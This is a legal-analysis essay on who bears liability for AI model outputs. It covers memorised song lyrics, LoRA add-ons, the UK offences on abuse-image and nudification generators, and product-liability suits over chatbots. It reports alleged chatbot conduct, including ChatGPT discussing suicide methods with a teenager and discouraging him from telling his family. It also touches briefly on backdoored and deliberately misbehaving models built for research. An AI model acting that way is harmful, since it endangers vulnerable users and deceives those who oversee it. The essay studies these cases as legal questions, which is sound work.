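The Munich case was about direct infringement. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known authors. According to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), from the Swiss collecting society SUISA, GEMA had found that ChatGPT would output the full lyrics of songs such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" in reply to very simple prompts.

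Researchers say that a model has memorised a text when it can reproduce it from its training data. The lyrics of a hit song appear on many web pages, so the model is trained to predict them many times during pretraining. It can therefore memorise a song even if no one at the company chose that song.

OpenAI's two main defences were that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for the output because ChatGPT only writes in response to their prompts. The court rejected both on 11 November 2025.

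The Munich court held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were copies, and that ChatGPT made further copies when it delivered them to users. European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to the training itself. The exception allows mining to extract information such as grammar and the relations between words, but in the court's view, retaining whole lyrics in a model goes beyond that.

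The court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the training data and had built and operated the system, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. Liability did not transfer to the users, who had only typed simple prompts, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. The reasoning seems right for someone who asks for the words to "Männer", since he contributes only the title and the model produces every line of the answer. It would be less persuasive if he had pasted in most of the song and asked ChatGPT to tidy it up, or had spent an afternoon getting around a filter.

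The court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). German law allows copyright damages only for intentional or negligent infringement, so the award implies that OpenAI was at least negligent, but not that anyone there wanted ChatGPT to reproduce Grönemeyer's lyrics.

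The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and SUISA expected it to go to higher courts. In July 2026 the same regional court ruled for GEMA again, against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the picture or song. They also applied American fair-use law to Suno's training in the United States and found against the company on that issue too. An English court had reached the opposite conclusion about memorisation in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. Two judgments from one regional court do not settle the law in Germany or the rest of Europe.

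### Choosing broad data

OpenAI chose to train on more text than anyone could read, knowing that the text would include songs, though it did not choose "Männer" specifically. It could have removed pages of lyrics or repeated copies of the same text, bought a licence from GEMA, or blocked song lyrics in ChatGPT's output. The Munich ruling treats the developer as responsible for choosing broad training data, whether or not it looked at each item.

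Memorised lyrics are also less accidental than many other side effects of training. When OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, goblins were not part of what it was trying to teach. But pretraining on a page of lyrics scores a model on how well it predicts the words on that page, and a model that has memorised the song would get a nearly perfect score. Training therefore rewards memorisation directly, even though the developer may dislike the result.

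This reasoning is a good basis for responsibility when broad data predictably contain a certain kind of material, such as song lyrics or newspaper articles, and the model repeats it. It is much weaker when the harmful output was nowhere in the data. ChatGPT made up the accusation that Mark Walters had embezzled money, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by removing a document that contained it.

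Choosing broad training data is also less blameworthy than choosing a specific text. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on Grönemeyer's complete works to sell a karaoke app without paying him. It would have knowingly chosen his songs and intended to reproduce them. German civil damages mainly compensate the owner, so the company might not pay more per song than OpenAI. But infringement can be a crime in Germany only if it is intentional rather than negligent.

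The American and German rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for its own copying, while *Cox* is about when a company is responsible for copying by others. If an American court decided that OpenAI itself had made the copy when ChatGPT output a song's lyrics, *Cox* would not protect it, although fair use might.

### Ultraman and Medusa in China

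Chinese courts have dealt with cases in which users did the narrow training on a company's platform. A company in Hangzhou offered general image models and a tool for fine-tuning them. Users uploaded pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and trained a LoRA, a small add-on to the model's weights. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes the resulting images as substantially similar to the original character. Once a user published a LoRA, anyone on the platform could use it to make more pictures of Ultraman.

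In *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v. Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, as CMS names the case, the company that held the Chinese rights sued only the platform, not the people who had trained the add-ons. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for contributory infringement, and an appeals court upheld the decision that December. The ruling treats the users as the direct infringers, but no user was ordered to pay anything. Song and Wang explain that the platform lost because it knew or should have known what its users were doing and had not taken effective action. The rights holder asked for 300,000 yuan and got 30,000, about $4,200, according to Hogan Lovells. In a separate Ultraman case in Guangzhou, a website generated the pictures for its users, and the court held the website itself liable for copying the character.

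In November 2025 a court in Shanghai heard a very similar dispute and reached a different result. A user had taken images of Medusa from the Chinese animated series in which she appears, used them to train add-ons that could draw her, and published the add-ons. The court held the user directly liable and cleared the platform. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the platform had a working complaints procedure and intellectual property rules in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

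The training was equally specific in both cases, and neither platform had picked the character. The platforms' liability depended on what they knew or should have known and how they responded, which is close to a test of negligence. The Hangzhou platform would have a better chance under *Cox*, since failing to notice infringement is very different from intending it. But the platform had recommended its users' Ultraman work on its homepage, and an American plaintiff would certainly call that advertising.

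## Criminal law: the UK offences on image generators

The rights holders in the Ultraman and Medusa cases sued over pictures that people had made with the models. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates two crimes that concern the model itself, and a person can commit either before anybody has made a picture. Section 72 covers tools for creating images of child sexual abuse. Section 99 covers tools for creating fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. Under both sections, the tool's purpose is part of the crime, and the prosecution has to prove it.

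AI-generated images of child abuse were already illegal in the UK. But according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders were adapting ordinary models to produce them and selling the adapted models, which were legal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such images removed from the internet, had found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. In *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026), the charity reported more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

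### Section 72: child abuse images

Section 72 makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" images of child abuse, or for helping to create them. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so a model's weights count. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for this use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

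The section gives no test for deciding what a model is "for". The most natural reading is that a model is for whatever its maker wanted it for, which would make the offence require purpose, the highest level of fault. English courts also presume that Parliament meant a serious crime to require a guilty mind unless the statute clearly rules that out. A prosecutor could reply that a model's design shows its purpose, whatever the maker says he intended. In most cases the two readings would give the same result, because hardly anyone adapts a model for this use by accident.

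People who possess or supply a model may not have trained it, so they have a defence if they prove that they did not know it was a generator of this kind and had no cause to suspect it. A supplier who ignored obvious signs is therefore guilty even if he never realised what the model was, which is close to a negligence test with the burden of proof on the defendant. Someone charged only with possession also has a defence if he proves that he was sent the model without requesting it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

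Makers cannot use the knowledge defence. If "for use" refers to the maker's aim, they do not need it, because someone who does not know that a model can produce such images has not made it for that purpose. If courts judged purpose by design alone, the lack of this defence would be a serious problem, because a maker could be convicted without knowing what the model can produce.

Under the possession offence in section 72, a court could also convict a person who had such a model on his laptop even if investigators never identified who trained it. This matters because, as the experiments on hidden behaviour showed, an expert may be able to tell from a model that someone trained it narrowly, but not who did it. Prosecutors would still have to show what the unknown trainer had adapted the model for.

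The law is more lenient towards websites that store models for their users. A site does not commit the offence by storing a user's model if it did not know what the model was and promptly removed it on finding out, even if it had cause to suspect. This rule might have helped the Hangzhou platform in the Ultraman case, which lost because it knew or should have known what its users were doing. But the exemption covers only storage, and a site that recommended a user's model on its homepage, as that platform did, would arguably be supplying it.

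Section 72 may not be in force yet. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, says that only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June. On 25 August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 and the matching sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland as "prospective". Making such a model before section 72 takes effect is not an offence under that section, but keeping it afterwards will be.

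### Section 99: fake intimate images

Section 99 took effect on 29 June 2026 and applies in England and Wales. That October the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent had already been a crime since 6 February, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Section 99 extends criminal liability to people who provide the tools, though possessing one is not an offence. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the two ministers responsible, told a fellow peer in a letter that the section targets those who design, supply and profit from nudification tools, whether apps, websites, AI models or bots.

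Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for this use. The defendant's own view of its purpose does not settle the question, so a man who advertises an app by promising to undress any woman in a photograph gains nothing by testifying that he built it for fashion designers. Under section 72, a jury that believed a similarly unlikely story might have to acquit. Prosecutors under the 2026 Act can also do without the defendant's private messages, which are often the hardest evidence to get, although any messages they did have would presumably count among the circumstances.

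The defendant has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. Hanson and Levitt say the basic offence also covers tools for consensual images. A company that makes synthetic pictures for adult performers with their permission therefore depends entirely on this defence. It would have to check that each customer was the person in the photograph or had that person's permission, and a tick-box saying "I have consent" would probably not be enough.

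The Home Office's human rights memorandum *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) calls this a strict liability offence. That is accurate in the sense that the prosecution does not have to prove what the defendant knew or wanted. But it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for this use. He can then avoid conviction by showing that he was careful enough. In practice the offence is closer to negligence than to the strict liability a manufacturer faces for a defective product.

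The Home Office gives two reasons for making the defendant prove his precautions. He knows what he did to prevent misuse, and requiring the prosecution to prove that he did too little would significantly limit the cases it could bring. The patient with the ulcer has the same difficulty as the prosecution, because she needs evidence from inside the chatbot company. However, she is asking for money, whereas a defendant can be imprisoned for three years under section 99, a severe penalty for someone who may have had an innocent purpose. The test of what a reasonable person would consider provides some protection, since a developer would find it hard not to notice that he was building and marketing something that looks like a nudification tool.

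The main differences are:

| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Child sexual abuse | Fake intimate images |
| Making, adapting, supplying | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | Not an offence |
| Test of purpose | Not defined | What a reasonable person would consider |
| Main defence | No knowledge and no cause to suspect (not for makers) | All reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use |
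| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) points out that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. A director or manager who consents to a company's offence, or knowingly ignores it in a way that amounts to "connivance", is personally guilty too.

### Applying the offences to three models

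The words "for use" in section 72 protect the developer of a general image model with ordinary safeguards, even if some users get around them. A developer that trained a model on a huge variety of pictures did not make it for creating images of abuse, even if it knows that a few people will misuse it. In its factsheet, the UK government promises that the section "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it is aimed at offenders who "optimise" models for abuse images, but neither statement appears in the section, which has no exemption for developers.

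The result would probably be the same even if the developer's own tests had shown that the safeguards sometimes failed. Releasing the chatbot in the known-flaw version of the painkiller example might be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for section 72 if "for use" refers to what the maker wanted. Under section 99, a reasonable person would not ordinarily consider a general model to be for making fake intimate images just because its filters were imperfect.

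The second model is the same one after somebody has fine-tuned it for the prohibited use. The modifier commits the making offence under whichever section applies, and the original developer does not. It is no defence that the model can still draw landscapes. That argument might help under the "tailored" test in *Cox*, but these offences depend on what the modifier adapted the model for, not on what else it can do. The amount of training is also irrelevant, because a small change to the weights can be an adaptation, and the section does not require the adapted model to work well.

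A side effect of fine-tuning is harder to classify. A modifier might train a general model on lawful pictures of consenting adult performers, intending it to depict invented characters, and then discover that it also produces convincing fakes of real people. When he finishes training it, he has probably not made it for that use, whether judged by his own intention or by a reasonable person's view. But section 99 also covers supply. If he sees that most of his customers want fakes of women they know and keeps selling it to them unchanged, a reasonable person could well conclude that he is now supplying it for that purpose, even though he trained it for a lawful one.

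The third model is a general one that a developer releases without safeguards. Under section 72, leaving out safeguards is not the same as making the model for abuse images. The developer may have wanted to save money, or may think that users should be responsible for what they create. Section 77 of the same Act creates an offence of running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. That offence, which was not in force in August, carries up to ten years in prison. It explicitly requires intention, so carelessness would not be enough there either.

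Section 99 is less predictable here. A developer that took no precautions cannot prove that it took all reasonable ones, but it needs that defence only if the prosecution has already proved that a reasonable person would consider the model to be for intimate images. A university that published an unfiltered model for research, with a plain description of what it was, would probably never need the defence. A company probably would if it released a model with the same training and weights on a forum where people swap fake nudes, advertising "no filters".

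Section 99 therefore gives anyone whose product could look like a nudification tool a strong reason to install safeguards, but it does not create a general duty to do so. Other developers have less reason to install them, even though their models might in total produce more fakes. If legislators want to reduce the number of images, they would need a separate rule for general models.

### Safety testers

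A developer that tests whether its model can produce illegal images will create one if the test succeeds. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The law therefore gave developers an excuse for not knowing whether their models could produce such images.

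Under the government's permit system, regulations can give a defence to people whom a minister has authorised to test models. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Parliament must approve the regulations, which can impose conditions and make it a crime to break them. An earlier draft covered only tests for child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the final version also covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

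For child abuse images, the British system makes testers get permission first, which is stricter than the way researchers normally treat model organisms. Hubinger's team and Sheshadri's team decided for themselves that their purpose justified training a model to misbehave. The stricter rule seems right, because an offender caught with a generator would also say he was doing research. The images can also harm real people, including the victims whose likenesses they use, whereas insecure code in a laboratory harms nobody until someone runs it.

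An unauthorised tester might have another defence. Both sections protect anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and she could argue that safety testing prevents crime. But she would have to prove this defence at her own trial, and it covers only the offences on generators, not older offences on the images. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's online safety law, have separate defences.

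The permits also affect what counts as "reasonable", because a court cannot fairly blame a developer for failing to run a test that would have been a crime. Once permits are available, a large company that never applied for one would have a much weaker excuse for not testing. Testing for fake intimate images is easier, since a developer can usually ask consenting adults to supply the photographs.

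### How American law infers purpose

An American prosecutor who wanted to charge a developer over its users' crimes would usually rely on the law of complicity, which covers people who help someone else commit a crime. Just Security explains that aiding and abetting requires intentionally assisting a crime with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Somebody also has to commit the crime, whereas the UK offences can be complete before anyone uses the image generator.

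The US Supreme Court took a similarly strict view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had helped the group by letting it use their services. The Court ruled for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had offered the Islamic State the same services as everyone else, and it was not enough that they knew the group was there and could have done more to remove it.

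Just Security compares two earlier prosecutions that show what prosecutors look for. One was of Backpage, a classified advertising website where many of the ads were for prostitution. The Justice Department seized the site in 2018 and charged seven people involved in running it. Two executives pleaded guilty and testified against the others, and a jury later convicted three more, one of them only of money laundering. The main charges were under the Travel Act, which makes facilitating prostitution an offence in itself but requires intent similar to that for aiding and abetting.

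In 2014 the department had charged FedEx with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. According to the indictment, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had all warned the company, and it kept shipping even after some pharmacy owners had been convicted. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial, and prosecutors dropped the case four days in. They gave no reason, but the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove the company intended illegal sales, and agents who talked to FedEx regularly had never told it to stop serving online pharmacies.

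Just Security identifies three differences between the cases that could reveal a developer's purpose:

- **How detailed the help was.** Backpage's staff rewrote advertisements to hide what was for sale and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. FedEx carried parcels.
- **Whom it served.** Much of Backpage's help was useful only to people advertising illegal services. FedEx treated the pharmacies like its other customers.
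- **How far the business was built around the crime.** Backpage went after the prostitution market when its competitor Craigslist left it. Pharmacy parcels were a tiny part of FedEx's trade.

Comparing the three image models with FedEx and Backpage is sensible and gives fairly clear results, although two prosecutions are a thin basis for a test and no court ruled on FedEx's intent. The general model with safeguards resembles FedEx's delivery service on every point. A model fine-tuned for illegal images and sold to people who wanted them is at least as bad as Backpage. The general model without safeguards would be hard to prosecute in America, because the developer gives criminals only the help it gives everyone else. That would change if the developer advertised the model to criminals, as it would under section 99.

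The US Justice Department seems unlikely to test the limits of developers' criminal liability soon. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that developers of neutral tools should not generally be responsible for other people's misuse, and that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency software, but added that the law is "technology neutral". The speech does not bind later prosecutors, and a model that someone has trained for a crime is not a neutral tool.

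### Specificity as evidence of criminal intent

The first of the three signs is close to specificity. Training a model on examples of one prohibited output is detailed help in the same way as rewriting an illegal advertisement line by line. It suggests intent because people without a criminal purpose so rarely do it. A standard formula for weighing evidence makes the point more exactly:

odds of intent after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if intent) ÷ P(evidence if no intent)

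Some invented figures show why training an image model specifically to make illegal images can be much stronger evidence of intent than releasing one without safeguards. Suppose that 90% of developers who want a tool for illegal images would fine-tune a model for that purpose, and that one in a thousand other developers would do so for some other reason. Evidence of such training then multiplies the odds of intent by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. Suppose also that 90% of the first group would release a model without safeguards, but so would 30% of the rest. Evidence that a developer left out the safeguards then multiplies the odds by only three. If the odds started at one to a thousand, the training would raise them to nearly even, and the missing safeguards would raise them to three to a thousand.

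Even odds are not proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a prosecutor would still want evidence such as the advertisements, customers or messages. The multiplier also depends on who the defendant is. If one in ten safety researchers had a legitimate reason for such training, the multiplier for a safety researcher would fall from 900 to nine. This is another argument for permits, which create an official record of who is testing what and so make it easier to tell an honest researcher from an offender with a cover story.

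Low specificity does not prove innocence, however. A man could take an ordinary model and, without changing its weights, write a system prompt that steers it towards fake nudes of real women, then sell subscriptions to customers who want nothing else. An expert who examined the model would find no trace of narrow training. The other two signs would still point to his purpose, and under section 99 he would be supplying a service that any reasonable person would recognise as a generator of fake nudes.

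## Rules that do not ask about intent: product liability and the EU test for modified models

A prosecutor who charges someone over an image generator has to show what the generator was for. The patient with the ulcer wants compensation, and her easiest route is to argue that the chatbot was a defective product. She would have to prove that it was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone at the company was at fault.

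American courts developed this kind of strict liability in the 1960s, in cases about goods such as power tools. They reasoned that a manufacturer can find and fix defects more easily than its customers can, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. Both reasons apply whether or not the manufacturer knew about the defect.

Most claims about AI concern defective design. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The patient should succeed under either test. People who tell a health chatbot about an ulcer expect it not to recommend a pill that makes ulcers bleed, and it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify leaving out a check for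 that risk. Her evidence would be the conversation, the packet and her hospital records in all five versions of the example.

Many other states also require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. This test is close to negligence, because the court again compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. But the court judges the design itself, so a developer that never suspected a flaw can still lose.

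The patient first has to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. Strict liability developed around physical objects, and courts have usually refused to extend it to words and ideas.

### A chatbot playing a character: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

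Character.AI supplied some characters and let users create others by writing a name, a description and a definition. Garcia alleged that even the characters users created relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. She also alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human. They stuttered, appeared to be typing, and often insisted they were real people. She did not have to show that anyone had chosen the particular replies her son received.

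In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead. Judge Anne Conway acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas or expressions as products. One court had rejected a claim that a video game inspired a stabbing, and another had rejected a claim about the text of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a woman said that the app had distracted the driver who hit her.

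Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint, treating what the characters had said about sex and suicide as content. She classed the lack of an age check, the characters' human mannerisms, and the absence of any way to report a conversation or block indecent material as design choices. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

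Oddly, this distinction means that the more deliberately a developer chooses an output, the more it looks like a message and the less like a malfunction. In the promotion version, the developer could argue that the recommendation expressed an opinion and so was not a product defect. The patient would do better to argue that the chatbot lacked a check for ulcers, and then the developer's several hundred dialogues would hardly matter.

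The same problem comes up with free speech. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' output, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out a human's expressive choice, but might not if the owners leave that choice to an AI. On that reasoning, a company that trained a chatbot to argue for a political position would have a better free-speech defence than one whose chatbot picked up the position by accident. The defence would not help the promotion developer much, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

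Google's part in the case shows how much easier it is to sue without proving knowledge. Garcia said that the app's underlying model was invented at Google, which also supplied the computing power. If Google had made a defective component, it could be liable regardless of what it knew. To claim that Google aided and abetted the app's maker, she had to allege actual knowledge, and Conway found that Garcia's account of Google's own research into the dangers of an earlier model was enough. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires intent or recklessness, but it failed because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Sewell, not at his mother.

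Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no trial tested them. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Later plaintiffs can use Conway's ruling as an argument, but it does not bind other courts.

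### A general assistant: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents' original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes conversations in which ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger. The first two of the complaint's seven claims are strict liability for defective design and strict liability for failure to warn, and the next two are the same claims in negligence.

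The Raines allege that general features of ChatGPT's model and app are defects. These include a memory for personal details, a human-like manner, and a tendency to agree with the user and prolong conversations. ChatGPT was not playing a character, and nobody had set it up to talk about suicide. The Raines argue that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website. If a jury agrees, it will not matter that the training was broad.

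OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

By then the Raines had added an allegation of intent. Their *First Amended Complaint* relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They allege that in May 2024, days before launching the model Adam used, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm, and instead told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when the subject was mental health. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from a list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. A one-page summary from the family's side, also titled *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes this as a change of theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

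The passages the Raines quote support a weaker claim. The old rule required refusal of content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not cover every conversation about suicide. The May 2024 text also required ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and the February 2025 text prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI may also have had a humane reason for the change, since a person in despair who gets a flat refusal may not seek help elsewhere.

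On this evidence, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be supportive and to stay in the conversation. That was b, the behaviour a trainer sets out to produce. As far as anyone has shown, replies that made a boy's plans seem reasonable were part of δ, the change that actually resulted, but not of b.

The Raines may have better evidence of fault in a post that OpenAI published on the day they sued. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this over time, but it did not say when. If OpenAI's tests had revealed the problem before Adam died, his case would resemble the known-flaw version of the painkiller example, and the messages about those tests would help his parents more than the Model Spec does.

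The case is still at an early stage, and the litigation could last for years. California's courts have combined it with similar lawsuits from several counties in a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which also represents the Raines. In July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

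### Where intent comes back

The Raines do not need to prove intent to win compensation, but proving it could increase their damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. California allows punitive damages if a plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes both an intention to injure and despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, so proof of reckless indifference may be enough.

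In a Californian civil case over the Ford Pinto, a jury awarded a badly burned 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in 1981. Grimshaw did not have to prove that Ford intended to harm its customers. The Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the same model of car in 1980.

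Intent still affects the amount of punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the most important consideration in reviewing such an award is how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, including whether the harm came from deliberate malice or an accident. It also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patient lost $200,000, punitive damages would therefore usually be limited to about $1.8 million. The promotion developer might pay a good part of that, because it had put ulcer patients into its own dialogues. A developer that had tested carefully and missed the flaw would pay only the $200,000 in compensation.

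Who inside the company had the intent also matters. In California, a company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it, or knowingly employed someone dangerous. If a junior employee wrote the dialogues to earn a bonus and no manager knew, the patient would probably get compensation but not punitive damages.

She might even prefer not to prove intent, because Californian law does not let an insurer pay for harm that its customer caused wilfully. If the developer is a small start-up with little money but good insurance, proving that someone meant to injure her could win her a larger judgment that no one could pay. A claim based only on a defect avoids that risk.

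In suicide cases, proving intent can also help establish causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. In 1960 a Californian appeals court made it easier to sue a defendant who had intentionally caused serious mental distress than one who had been careless. Courts may have to decide in the San Francisco cases how far that reluctance extends to strict product liability.

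### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software of all kinds as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes the directive as treating AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of the manufacturer's state of mind.

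The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It does not cover harm to reputation or purely financial loss, so neither Mark Walters nor a songwriter could have used it. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

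Claimants should find it easier to prove their case than in America. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The developer in the patient's case would therefore gain little by withholding its training data. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

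Manufacturers still have one defence relevant to hidden behaviour. Unless a member state has removed it, they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it does not help a developer that failed to read the research. The defence might help a developer whose model contained the kind of undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described. It is unlikely to cover the side effects of narrow fine-tuning, because a few hundred questions will often reveal them.

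### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a chain of physiotherapy clinics in Germany downloads a general model, fine-tunes it on the sports-clinic transcripts from the side-effect version and offers it to patients. Under the Directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer itself. Where product-safety rules do not define a substantial modification, it is one that meets two conditions:

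- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on how much training the modifier did or what it intended. If the fine-tuning taught the model to recommend the painkiller to people with ulcers, it increased the risk, and the clinics would probably have to compensate an injured patient.

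The clinics would not be liable if they proved that the defect lay in a part of the product that their modification had not affected. This rule is easier to apply to a car, where changing the seats does not affect the brakes, than to a language model, where fine-tuning can have side effects on unrelated subjects, as in the insecure-code experiments.

If the clinics had trained a LoRA add-on, their expert could remove it and repeat the patient's question many times. If the model recommended the pill just as often without the add-on, the defect was probably already in the original model, and the patient should sue its developer. If both the original model and the add-on had contributed, she could recover the full amount from either company, and the two would divide it between themselves.

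Some original developers could also remain liable because of the words "outside the original manufacturer's control". The Directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, runs the training on its own computers and can refuse a customer's data seems to have consented. It is less clear whether a licence that lets anyone modify downloaded weights amounts to consent, and courts will have to decide.

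The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue companies that were at fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Victims whose harm falls outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Blaming the model

Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. When the customer sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

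California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from asserting as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that someone else shares the fault.

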